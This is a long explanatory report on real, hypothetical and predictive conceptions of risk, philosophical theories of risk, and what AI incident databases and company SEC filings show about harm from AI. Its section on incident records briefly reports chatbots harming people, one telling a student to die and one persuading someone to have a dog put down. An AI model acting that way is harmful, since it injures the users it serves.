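# Real, Hypothetical and Predictive Risk: Three Conceptions of Risk and What Each Leaves Out

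## What the three conceptions of risk mean

In everyday speech, a risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. Insurers, engineers, economists and philosophers have each given the word more exact meanings, and people who argue about technology policy draw on all of them. A legislator who speaks of "the risks of AI" may mean harm that people are already suffering, harm that someone has imagined and described, or harm whose likelihood someone has calculated or forecast. This report calls these real, hypothetical and predictive risk. Each rests on a different kind of evidence, and people who argue about whether a danger is "real" often disagree about what evidence should count.

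### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage that someone or something has suffered. A hazard is a possible source of harm, however unlikely that harm is. A chemical works, for example, is a hazard even if it never explodes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) bases its AI vocabulary on this distinction. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident, so near misses count as hazards. Harm can also occur before anyone uses a system, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on somebody else's material.

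Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In their example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area, because the explosion would harm more people, even though it is no more likely.

The usual way to combine the two is to calculate an expected value by multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding the results. Gough (1988), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, a review of the risk literature written for environmental policy in New Zealand, compares two actions. Action 1 has three possible outcomes, worth 0.5, 3 and 5, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Its expected value is 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.2. Action 2 has a 0.001 chance of 1,000 and a 0.999 chance of 1, so its expected value is 1 + 0.999 = 1.999. Someone who maximises expected value therefore takes Action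 1, while someone who compares only the worst outcomes (0.5 against 1) or only the best (5 against 1,000) takes Action 2.

Gough objects that the method makes the two halves of Action 2, a remote chance of a fortune and a near-certain small gain, contribute almost the same amount to the total, although they are quite different prospects. The problem is clearer with losses such as deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths has the same expected value as one certain death, and the figure alone does not show which a decision-maker faces.

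Even so, some risk analysts regard probability times severity as the only correct meaning of "risk". The usage is fairly young. People have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) it was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of nuclear power plants, that introduced the word into risk analysis in this sense. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, counts it as one of five common technical meanings, and smoking supplies an example of each:

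- An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is a major health risk.
- The probability of the event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
- The statistical expectation value, or probability times severity. The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
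- A decision made with known probabilities. Whether to smoke is a "decision under risk", because researchers know the odds of the various diseases so well.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about smoking and still give different answers to the question "what is the risk?" One names a disease and the other gives a percentage. Much the same happens with AI, where a speaker who calls automated fraud "a risk" has named an event or a cause and has said nothing yet about its probability. (Philosophers also dispute whether probability belongs at the centre of the idea at all, or whether a bad outcome's closeness to the actual world, or its departure from the normal course of things, should take its place.)

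### Risk, uncertainty and precaution

The last item on Hansson's list depends on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight made famous. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference generally depends on whether there is a group of similar cases. An insurer can pool thousands of houses and learn from experience how many burn down in a year. Someone judging a situation that is "in a high degree unique" must rely on opinion because there is no such group.

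Gough instead calls a situation risky if the possible outcomes are well known and the relevant experts can agree on their probabilities. If either condition fails, the situation is uncertain. This definition is easier to apply to public decisions, but it has the awkward consequence that a danger could change from uncertain to risky simply because the experts came to agree, even if they agreed on the wrong probabilities.

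Hansson doubts that clear cases of risk exist outside textbook examples such as fair coins and dice. He argues that people who treat a real decision as one with known probabilities are choosing to simplify it. This is often harmless. Engineers with long records of a component's failures can take its failure rate as given, whereas they need to keep revising an estimate for a new type of component. But experts have made mistakes before, and the chance that they are wrong may be a large part of what the public has to fear from a complex technology.

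Governments often have to act before they know whether a harm will occur. Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof is not a sufficient reason to put off preventing the harm. The standard wording, Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, is limited to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to cost-effective measures against them.

The principle departs from ordinary scientific practice, which places the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Nobody would want the airline to wait for scientific proof before grounding the plane, since a needless delay is far less harmful than a flight with a failing engine. But people disagree about how much evidence should be enough to ban a chemical, since a needless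 ban may be expensive.

### What each conception claims

A claim of real risk is a claim that harm is occurring now. The evidence for it is a record of the harm, such as complaints, incident reports, injury counts or court findings. A good record shows that the harm can happen, because it already has. But records are useless for unprecedented events, and they can miss harm that is going on all the time.

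Hansson illustrates this with three imaginary chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five people in a thousand. Substance A causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone otherwise gets, so doctors can identify the victims. Substance B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Nobody can tell which patients it made ill, but Hansson takes the rise to be visible in the statistics. With exactly 1,000 people, the rise would be harder to detect than Hansson allows, because chance alone would produce 15 or more leukaemia cases about one time in twelve. Substance C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, a rise too small to distinguish from random variation. A regulator who acted only on recorded harm would act on A, probably on B, and never on C, although all three harm the same number of people.

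Hypothetical risk is a claim that a harm could happen. Somebody describes a chain of steps leading from the present to the harm and argues that each step could occur. The evidence is that argument, perhaps with a near miss to support one of the steps. There is no record of the harm and no estimate of its probability. A hypothetical risk can still be likely; the first crash of a new aircraft is hypothetical until it happens. Hypothetical risks are hard to compare because a far-fetched scenario can look as coherent on paper as a probable one, so the arguments give a government little help in deciding which one to spend money on.

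Predictive risk is a numerical estimate of a harm's likelihood or size, produced by a model or by people making explicit forecasts. These estimates let people compare risks and, when the event is frequent enough, check the estimates against outcomes. Their accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them. Gough notes that two experts with the same information can reach quite different estimates, because they fill gaps in the data differently or bring different moral attitudes to their assumptions.

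### The four measures of 1976

In 1976, Starr, Rudman and Whipple instead distinguished four measures of future risk, which they illustrated with air travel. Gough retells the example in a New Zealand setting.

| Measure | What determines it | In the air travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Future circumstances, once they have fully developed | No one has it yet |
| Statistical risk | Currently available data, usually of the kind insurers use | The travel insurer, from recorded events and the number of people flying |
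| Predicted risk | Models of a system, built from historical data | The air traffic controller, from such models |
| Perceived risk | An individual's intuition | The passenger, in deciding how much insurance to buy |

Gough matches a person to three of the measures but nobody to real risk, and the difficulty is that nobody can know real risk in advance. In the 1976 sense, the real risk of flying this year depends on what happens on this year's flights, so by the time anyone can count the accidents, the passengers have already taken the risk. The count also requires a period with an end. Someone can add up the injuries when a ski season ends, but "the risk from AI" has no set end date.

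Gough argues that when people call a risk "real" or "actual" in a policy debate, they usually mean a statistic. She illustrates this with skiing. Dividing last year's injuries by last year's skiers gives a fact about last year. Applying that rate to the coming season makes it a statistical risk, which is already a simple prediction. The real risk for the coming season is a different number, and nobody knows it. Using the statistical risk in its place is reasonable when the record is long and conditions are stable. According to Gough, it goes wrong when the data are too general for the purpose, cover too short a period or come from a different population, or when the event is very rare. Several of these problems can easily occur together with new AI systems.

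Gough also reports that perceived risk and predicted risk are commonly the highest and lowest estimates of real risk, with statistical risk between them. This may hold for familiar technologies. In general, it is hard to check whether real risk lies between the highest and lowest estimates, because nobody can measure real risk beforehand.

Some philosophers use "real risk" in another way. For Paul Thompson, it is the combination of chance and bad consequence that exists in the world, whether or not anyone knows of it. This fits common sense, since a person who picks up a venomous snake believing it is harmless is surely running a risk. Valverde (1991), in *The Cognitive Status of Risk*, replied that analysts cannot observe real risk in this sense, so if a good estimate is one that lies close to it, they cannot find out how close an estimate is. He allowed that real risk might serve as an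 ideal to strive for, but thought it a mistake to suppose that there are exact values for analysts to find.

Waiting for the outcome only partly answers Valverde. After a thousand similar flights, a forecaster can compare the predicted rate of some fault with the observed rate. But when an event may never recur, the forecaster learns only whether it happened, and either result is compatible with a forecast of 10%.

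In this report, "real risk" without further comment means harm that is already occurring, not either of these other senses. The predicted risk of 1976 is one kind of predictive risk, which also includes forecasts that people make by judgment. Statistical risk belongs to both the real and predictive conceptions, because it is a claim about the future based on a record. Hypothetical risk has no counterpart among the four measures, because all four are ways of judging how large a risk is, and a scenario alone does not specify a size.

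### One danger described three ways

The three conceptions do not sort dangers into three groups, with, say, biased hiring software in one and runaway machines in another. To see why, suppose that a pharmacy chain puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about doses.

Over six months the chain receives 14 complaints about wrong answers, two of them from customers who followed the advice and ended up in hospital. That is real risk, and in the OECD's terms the two hospital cases are incidents. A case in which another customer noticed the error before taking anything would be a near miss, and therefore a hazard.

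A pharmacist on the staff has a different worry. The company that supplies the drug database might switch some entries from milligrams to micrograms. If the assistant kept reading the new figures as milligrams, everyone who asked about those drugs would get a dose a thousand times too high. This risk is hypothetical because nothing of the kind has happened and the pharmacist has no idea how likely it is.

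Meanwhile, an engineer asks the assistant 10,000 sample questions and finds 12 dangerously wrong answers, a rate of 0.12%. Customers ask about 50,000 questions a month, so the engineer predicts about 60 dangerous answers a month, or 360 in six months.

All three describe the same danger, that a customer will take the wrong dose. The 14 complaints and the 360 predicted errors can both be correct if most customers notice the mistake, come to no harm, or never connect an illness with the advice. The sample questions may also have been harder than the ones customers ask. The chain therefore has reason to look for harm missing from its complaints file and to check the engineer's test. Neither figure does much to address the pharmacist's worry. The engineer's calculation spreads errors evenly, about two a day, whereas a change of units could produce hundreds before anyone noticed. If the chain's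 managers use the 14 complaints as a guide to the next six months, they have turned a record of harm into a statistical risk, perhaps without noticing.

### Why the choice matters in AI policy

Legislators have already used the difference between risk and harm in drafting AI laws. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which ties safety requirements to levels of risk, with Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was based on harm and never became law. The paper also shows how easily the two terms are confused. It explains that risk implies something that has not yet occurred, but then gives as a clear example an Amazon recruiting tool that had favoured male candidates over female ones, which is a harm by the definitions above.

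In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that some risks from the most capable AI systems have already led to documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Governments deciding when to act therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

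The answer to that dilemma depends heavily on which kind of evidence a government will accept, and writers on AI policy disagree about which kind should come first. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain scarce. By contrast, several AI companies acted on a possible harm in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. A rule that counted only documented harm would not have required those safeguards.

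## Philosophical accounts of what a risk is

Philosophers have asked what makes any risk larger than another, whereas most public arguments are about how large a particular risk is. Three accounts dominate the philosophical discussion. Their proponents mostly set severity aside by comparing events that would be equally bad, so "risk" here means only what the usual formula, probability times severity, treats as probability.

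The orthodox view is the probabilistic account, on which the risk of an event is its probability given a body of evidence. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, reject this account but grant that it is attractive because it lets people say how much riskier one thing is than another and use the probabilities directly in decision theory.

Duncan Pritchard (2015) proposed the modal account as a replacement. On this account, the less the actual world would have to change for an event to happen, the higher the risk of that event. Philosophers put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A possible world is close if it differs little from the actual one, and an event is high-risk if it happens in some close world. Someone who sits on a skyscraper roof in a thunderstorm, holding a metal aerial, is at high risk from lightning even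 if the probability of a strike is low.

The normic account, which Ebert, Smith and Durbach proposed in *Varieties of Risk* (2020), replaces closeness with normalcy, so that the more normal an event would be, the higher its risk. An event is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would call for a special explanation. If a car fails to start when the driver turns the key, there must be some explanation, such as a flat battery. Rarity alone does not make an event abnormal. Any given set of six lottery numbers hardly ever comes up, but some set has to, and whichever one does needs no special explanation.

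*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) describes a case where the normic and modal accounts give different results. A woman who cannot digest lactose eats a cheese sandwich for lunch. A stomach ache that evening would need no special explanation, so its normic risk is high. But if the cheese was vegan and she didn't know it, the modal risk is low.

### Pritchard's two bombs

Pritchard bases his case against the probabilistic account on two imaginary bombs. In each case, an evil scientist has hidden the bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find or disarm it in time. The lottery bomb will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery, a chance of about 1 in 14 million. The long-shot bomb will explode only if three things happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in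 the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of all three happening are also 1 in 14 million.

On the probabilistic account, the two bombs are equally risky. Pritchard finds the lottery bomb "clearly far more risky", because a few coloured balls need only fall in a certain way for it to explode, whereas much about the world would have to be different for the long-shot bomb to explode. The lottery bomb is also riskier on the normic account, but there the reason is that the Queen speaking a sentence of Polish would need special explanation and a winning set of numbers would not.

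Other people share this intuition only in part. Ebert and his co-authors put the two cases to 105 people in the UK and asked them to imagine living in the affected area. Of these, 55 would rather face the long-shot bomb and 17 the lottery bomb. But when asked about risk, 61 judged the two equally risky, and only about a third judged the lottery bomb riskier. Many people evidently preferred one bomb to the other without thinking it less likely to go off.

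Ebert and colleagues suggest several explanations that are compatible with the probabilistic account. People may find a lottery draw easier to imagine, and psychologists have found that people tend to judge easily imagined events more probable. Readers may also doubt the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 for a bet that one small club would be drawn against Manchester City in the FA Cup and beat them by ten goals. If the three long shots were independent and each had about those odds, the chance of an explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion. Anyone who thought the long-shot bomb safer would then be right about the probabilities.

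Hirvelä and Paterson reply that people use mental shortcuts when they lack the relevant facts, and in this case they are told the odds. This is a fair reply to the point about imagination. It doesn't address disbelief, because a reader who rejects the stated odds still relies on their own estimate.

A stronger case for the normic account comes from a pair of bus accidents that earlier writers had discussed. In the first, a bus injures a pedestrian, nobody sees whose bus it was, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that street. In the second, the companies run equal shares of the buses, and the pedestrian, who is known to be 75% reliable as a witness, testifies that it was a Blue Bus. The probability that the company was responsible is the same in both cases, yet many people think that a court could hold it liable on the testimony but not on the statistic.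 The normic account can explain the difference, because a mistake by the witness would need an explanation, whereas the bus being one of the other 25% would not. A defender of the probabilistic account could reply that the reluctance to rely on the statistic has little to do with the risk of error. A court that accepted the statistic would make the Blue Bus Company pay for every accident that nobody saw, including the quarter that its competitors caused.

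### The asbestos wall

The main objection to the modal account is that it assigns maximal risk to anything that is true or will turn out to be true, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into the wall of a West Australian house built in the 1970s. The modal risk is maximal if the wall contains asbestos and lower if it does not. O'Sullivan and Mace add a neighbour with an identical house and the same evidence, whose wall happens to be free of asbestos. The two ought to take the same precautions, but on the modal account their risks differ.

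Pritchard accepts this and distinguishes the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. On this view risk is an objective feature of the world, like the height of a mountain, and a careful person with poor evidence can be wrong about it. Martin Smith, who helped develop the normic account, argues that this distinction does not help the person with the drill. A low modal risk of asbestos means that there is none in this wall or in its counterpart in any similar world. Anyone with good enough grounds to believe that already has good enough grounds to believe that the wall is free of asbestos, and doesn't need the idea of risk. Smith's reply seems right as far as decisions go. In *Are all truths maximally risky?*, Grossi nevertheless defends the claim that every truth is maximally risky, and treats both modal and probabilistic risk as legitimate notions.

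### Whether small risks add up

The normic account avoids this problem, because abnormal things do happen. It also fits a common way of reasoning that is strictly invalid on the probabilistic account. Suppose someone could be late for work only if their car broke down or there was a traffic jam. The car is new and the roads are quiet, so a friend concludes that the risk of being late is low. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning and find it in official practice too. Some regulators disregard every risk below a fixed threshold, and criminal courts apply the standard of proof separately to each element of a crime.

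Small risks add up when risk is measured by probability. To convict someone of theft, a prosecutor may have to prove that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it and had no permission. If each is 95% certain and the three are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false. On the normic and modal accounts, the risk that at least one of several things will happen is never higher than the risk of the most normal or the closest of them, respectively. The friend's reassurance and the court's practice are therefore valid on both accounts.

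But the same feature leads to the best objection to the normic account. Ebert and colleagues raise it themselves with a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. The odds against this are about a billion to one, so the bomb is some 80 times less likely to explode than the original lottery bomb. Yet the normic and modal accounts both count the two bombs as equally risky, because either explosion would require only that six particular balls come up, and would need no explanation. Ebert and colleagues respond by becoming pluralists, holding that the ordinary idea of risk contains both a probabilistic and a normic notion and that neither fully accounts for it alone.

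Hirvelä and Paterson would rather repair the theory. They trace the trouble to what they call the privileged world problem. On the modal and normic accounts, a single very close or very normal world is enough to make an event maximally risky, however few other worlds contain it. On their own theory, an event's risk depends both on how close the worlds containing it are and on what proportion of all possible worlds they make up. Smith (2026) defends the normic account in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, arguing that a different reading of "maximal risk" partly avoids these criticisms.

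### What the concept of risk is for

O'Sullivan and Mace try to break the deadlock by asking what people would lose if they had no concept of risk. They imagine a community that has the concept of danger but not of risk. Its members know to flee from a crocodile. Suppose one of them can cross a river either at a nearby ford that may have flooded or at a safe one three times as far away. Neither option is dangerous, but she still needs some way to weigh a certain long walk against a possible wasted one. From such cases they conclude that the purpose of the concept of risk is to guide decisions under uncertainty so as to reduce bad outcomes. They then ask which account of risk best serves that purpose.

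The central case is a woman with no known heart trouble who is deciding whether to run a marathon. The modal account is useless to her because her modal risk depends on whether she has a hidden heart condition, and she does not know whether she has one. The probabilistic account is more useful, since medical reviews put sudden cardiac deaths at between 0.6 and 1.9 per 100,000 runners. But rates differ by sex, age and experience, and most people could not work out the figure for someone like themselves. On the normic account, her risk is low because her death would call for a special explanation, which she can easily see.

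A city councillor deciding whether to hold the race, however, needs to know how likely it is that somebody will die, and how much buying defibrillators would lower that probability. On the normic account, the risk that somebody will die is also low, because each runner's death would be abnormal. But with 10,000 runners and one death per 100,000, the chance of at least one death is about one in ten.

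O'Sullivan and Mace also find a use for the modal account. If an undetected asteroid is heading for Earth, a collision is in one sense a high risk, even though no one has any evidence of it. They therefore describe a single concept with normic risk at its core, probabilistic risk at its periphery, where decisions affect many people, and modal risk at its outer edge, mainly in philosophy.

The councillor's case is convincing, but the argument that individuals do better with normic risk is less so. O'Sullivan and Mace support it with a runner who has a 50% chance of having inherited a parent's heart condition. They say that her probability of dying in the race is still fairly low, whereas her normic risk is high, because her death would no longer need much explaining. On their own illustrative figures, though, someone who has the condition faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000, so hers is about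 1 in 4,000, which is 25 times the rate for runners in general. Her probability of dying reflects this difference, and it also shows that she would very probably survive, which her normic risk does not. She doesn't have access to the number, but a doctor could give it to her.

### Whether risk exists apart from a model of it

The undetected asteroid is also relevant to the older dispute between Paul Thompson and Valverde about real risk. Thompson held that real risk exists whether or not anyone knows of it, and he distinguished it from observed risk and perceived risk. Observed risk is what someone measures with a theoretical model, so it resembles the predicted risk of the 1976 classification, and any difference between it and real risk is an error in the analysis. Perceived risk is an estimate of real risk that someone makes without a model, and they have made an error of judgment if it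 differs from the real risk.

Valverde contrasts Thompson's realism with an antirealist view, on which risk is a way of organising evidence about threats and does not exist independently of what people know. Thompson counts a risk as real when there is sufficient reason to suspect a sequence of causes that would produce the unwanted event. This test is hard to reconcile with Thompson's own definition, because what people have reason to suspect depends on what they know. Valverde objects that causes usually make their effects more likely without guaranteeing them, and amends the test to require a sequence that could produce the event "with high probability". The amended test is too strict, because under it a reactor with a one-in-a-million chance of meltdown each year would pose no real risk, and neither would most of the rare disasters that governments plan for.

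Some of the disagreement disappears once we specify which facts a risk is relative to. Given every fact about the asteroid's path, it will either hit Earth or miss, so the risk is either 0 or 100%. A risk of 10% can exist independently of anyone's knowledge only where the process itself is random, as physicists generally take radioactive decay to be. In other cases, the figure is relative to someone's evidence or model, and it can still be a bad figure if that person has misread the evidence or ignored much of it.

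### What this means for the three conceptions

Predictive risk depends on the probabilistic account. Closeness and normalcy can rank events, but they don't give a forecaster numbers to add up or compare with a count of outcomes. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) see a difficulty in applying the probabilistic account to general-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks, including ones its developers never planned. The EU's AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Developers could easily foresee that someone would manipulate a code-writing system into producing malware, but it is unclear how they could have estimated the probability before the system was widely used. Use then supplies some of the missing data, so the difficulty is greatest for new systems and new abilities.

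For a hypothetical risk, closeness is often more practical to assess than probability. The pharmacist in the earlier example, who fears that a supplier will switch some doses from milligrams to micrograms, cannot give a probability but can ask how much would have to change for the harm to occur. If the assistant never checks units, a single edit at another company would be enough. If it also rejects any dose outside the normal range, that check would have to fail too, so the harm is further away. This helps the pharmacy chain find a safeguard but does not show how much the safeguard is worth, because equally close outcomes can differ greatly in probability, as lottery results with odds of one in 14 million and one in a billion do. A scenario therefore needs to pass other tests before anyone spends heavily on it.

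A record of harm proves that the harm is possible, but not that it is likely to happen again. If the chain has corrected the fault behind its 14 complaints, a repeat could now be both remote and abnormal. If it has not, a fifteenth wrong answer would not be surprising, and the normic risk is high. That risk would be just as high if the 14 complaints had come from 300 million questions instead of 300,000, although a manager deciding whether to switch the assistant off would want to know how many questions there were.

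## Records of harm that has already happened

Public records of harm from AI almost never show how much people used the system involved. They are still the main evidence of real risk, and many entries are detailed enough to show how the harm happened.

### How an incident database is built

Researchers who study harm from AI mostly draw on three public collections. The AI Incident Database takes submissions, which volunteer editors review, grouping media reports of the same event. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counts 869 incidents in the database as of January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to review its entries. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead collects news reports automatically and sorts them into events.

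These collections define incidents differently. The OECD's definition covers harm whether or not the public hears of it. The AIAAIC's definition, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), covers only a sudden event that "becomes public", so it excludes harm that nobody publicises. In practice the OECD's monitor misses such harm too, because it depends on the news.

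Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the AI Incident Database in counting a single harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, which includes any later lawsuits or fines. In one of its cases from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In another from that month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Each counts as one incident, although the second affected far more people. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* makes such differences easier to see by adding severity scores in ten categories of harm.

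Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three collections into a list of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 come from the two collections that people curate and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor alone. An AI model discarded news events in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates. The model was instructed to keep two records separate when in doubt, so the total probably includes some incidents twice. The total also includes allegations, because the researchers count harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint as reported harm.

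### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a measure of use, such as conversations, decisions or miles, and none of the three databases has such a measure. An incident also enters a database only if somebody notices the harm and connects it with an AI system, a journalist thinks it worth a story, and a contributor or an automatic search finds the story. Of the pharmacy chain's 14 complaints, perhaps only the two hospital cases would interest a newspaper. The hundreds of wrong answers predicted by the engineer would leave no public trace.

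Trends in incident counts are hard to interpret. Among incidents involving companies listed in the United States, figures from Allmendinger and colleagues imply a rise from roughly 50 a quarter in 2021 to roughly 95 a quarter in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and the use of AI has surely more than doubled since then, so the harm per use may well have fallen. But journalists' interest in AI has also changed, and the count alone can't separate changes in harm from changes in coverage. Counts for the latest months are also incomplete, because incidents are often recorded long after the harm begins. Where the databases give both dates, the median delay is 117 days, and a quarter of cases take more than 485 days.

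Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could be because its products do more harm, because so many people use them, or because reporters watch it closely.

A single incident can be very informative. In October 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. It could tell from this one crash that the software could respond dangerously to a collision and that every car running it had the same fault, without knowing the crash rate.

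*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Such a system would make records of harm less dependent on the press. It would produce rates of harm only if companies also had to report how much people use their AI systems.

### Whom generative AI has harmed

Li and colleagues read through the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository and picked out 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). Two of the researchers coded each incident for who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong.

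The most common cause was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. Many of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Fraudsters imitated company executives, political operatives spread false stories about candidates, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. Developers' collection and use of data contributed to 86 incidents. Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, such as a flood of machine-written submissions to a magazine, contributed to 80. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56. An incident could have several causes. When lawyers presented invented cases in court, for example, Li and colleagues blamed both the system that made them up and the person who had not checked them.

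Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Among users who were harmed, the most common cause was hallucination. Li and colleagues see this pattern as a breakdown of accountability, since the people who choose to use generative AI get most of the benefits while others bear most of the harm.

The record supports this conclusion only in part. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational and easily understood harms such as deepfakes, which nearly always harm someone other than the user, are over-reported. They add that users may bear most of the gradual harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or a decline in critical thinking, which rarely appear in a database of sudden events. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person dealing directly with the system and that most were not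 malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. That is plausible, since older systems could not produce a convincing video of a finance director, but a change in what journalists cover would have a similar effect.

Their method also adds some imagined harm to the record. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been hurt, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The coders treated the decision as a mistake that had caused serious harm, although nobody knew whether the dog could have recovered. In this report's terms, part of that entry is a hypothetical risk.

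Even so, records can correct what experts expect. Rao and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the risks described in a large collection of academic work and in model cards, the documents that developers write to accompany published AI models. Both academics and developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the database. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on how people choose to use a system.

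### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues used the record to find out whether companies had named a risk before it turned into harm. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. An AI model sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 74 earlier frameworks. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

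The researchers excluded most of the 9,001 incidents because 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC and another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the event. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company had named that type of risk in its filings by the time the harm began, and whether it named the risk or reported the incident afterwards.

| | Risk type named before the incident | Risk type not named before |
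|---|---|---|
| **Named or reported afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not named or reported afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

So half the incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Disclosure varied widely with the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, gives false information or comes under attack. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to a society's shared information, and the concentration of power. The change that made the Turkish news outlets lose their readers is one of these harms.

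Companies probably left out harms to the public at large because those harms cost them little. A car crash can lead to a recall and a lawsuit against the maker, whereas harm to the public seldom gives any one person a legal claim. However, Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe the costs, so they can't rule out that some of these harms were expensive and the companies left them out anyway.

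When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, they found that companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms beforehand by chance, compared with the 1% they observed. Independent coders also checked a sample of 94 matches between a filing and an incident, and found that in 89 of them the filing described the kind of harm that occurred. The size of the gap depends much more on how finely the risks are divided. With 7 broad domains instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of all incidents falls from 50% to 42%, and the undisclosed share of social system harms from 98% to 58%. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer division by arguing that a warning about inaccurate chatbots would otherwise count as a warning about damage to public information. That seems right, but the 2% figure is then less secure than the finding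 that companies disclose social system harms less often than system failures, which held at every level of detail.

The figure of one half also does not apply to AI incidents in general. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because the databases often name no company for it and scammers are not companies that file with the SEC. The sample also excludes private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

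The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it barely moved for social system harms. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Most came in a wave after ChatGPT's release, when AI risk had become a common topic. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company, so companies do not seem to have learned to disclose risks from their own incidents.

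A filing counts as disclosure even if it describes a harm only as possible. The codebook in the paper's appendix therefore has three further labels, for passages that present a harm as hypothetical, as having happened elsewhere, or as having happened to the company or through its own AI. The paper gives no totals for these labels. The nearest figure it gives is for incidents that companies reported themselves, which were 33 of the 1,901, or 1.7%. In the 845 cases where a company named the risk both before and after the incident, it usually left the wording unchanged (378) or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk (368).

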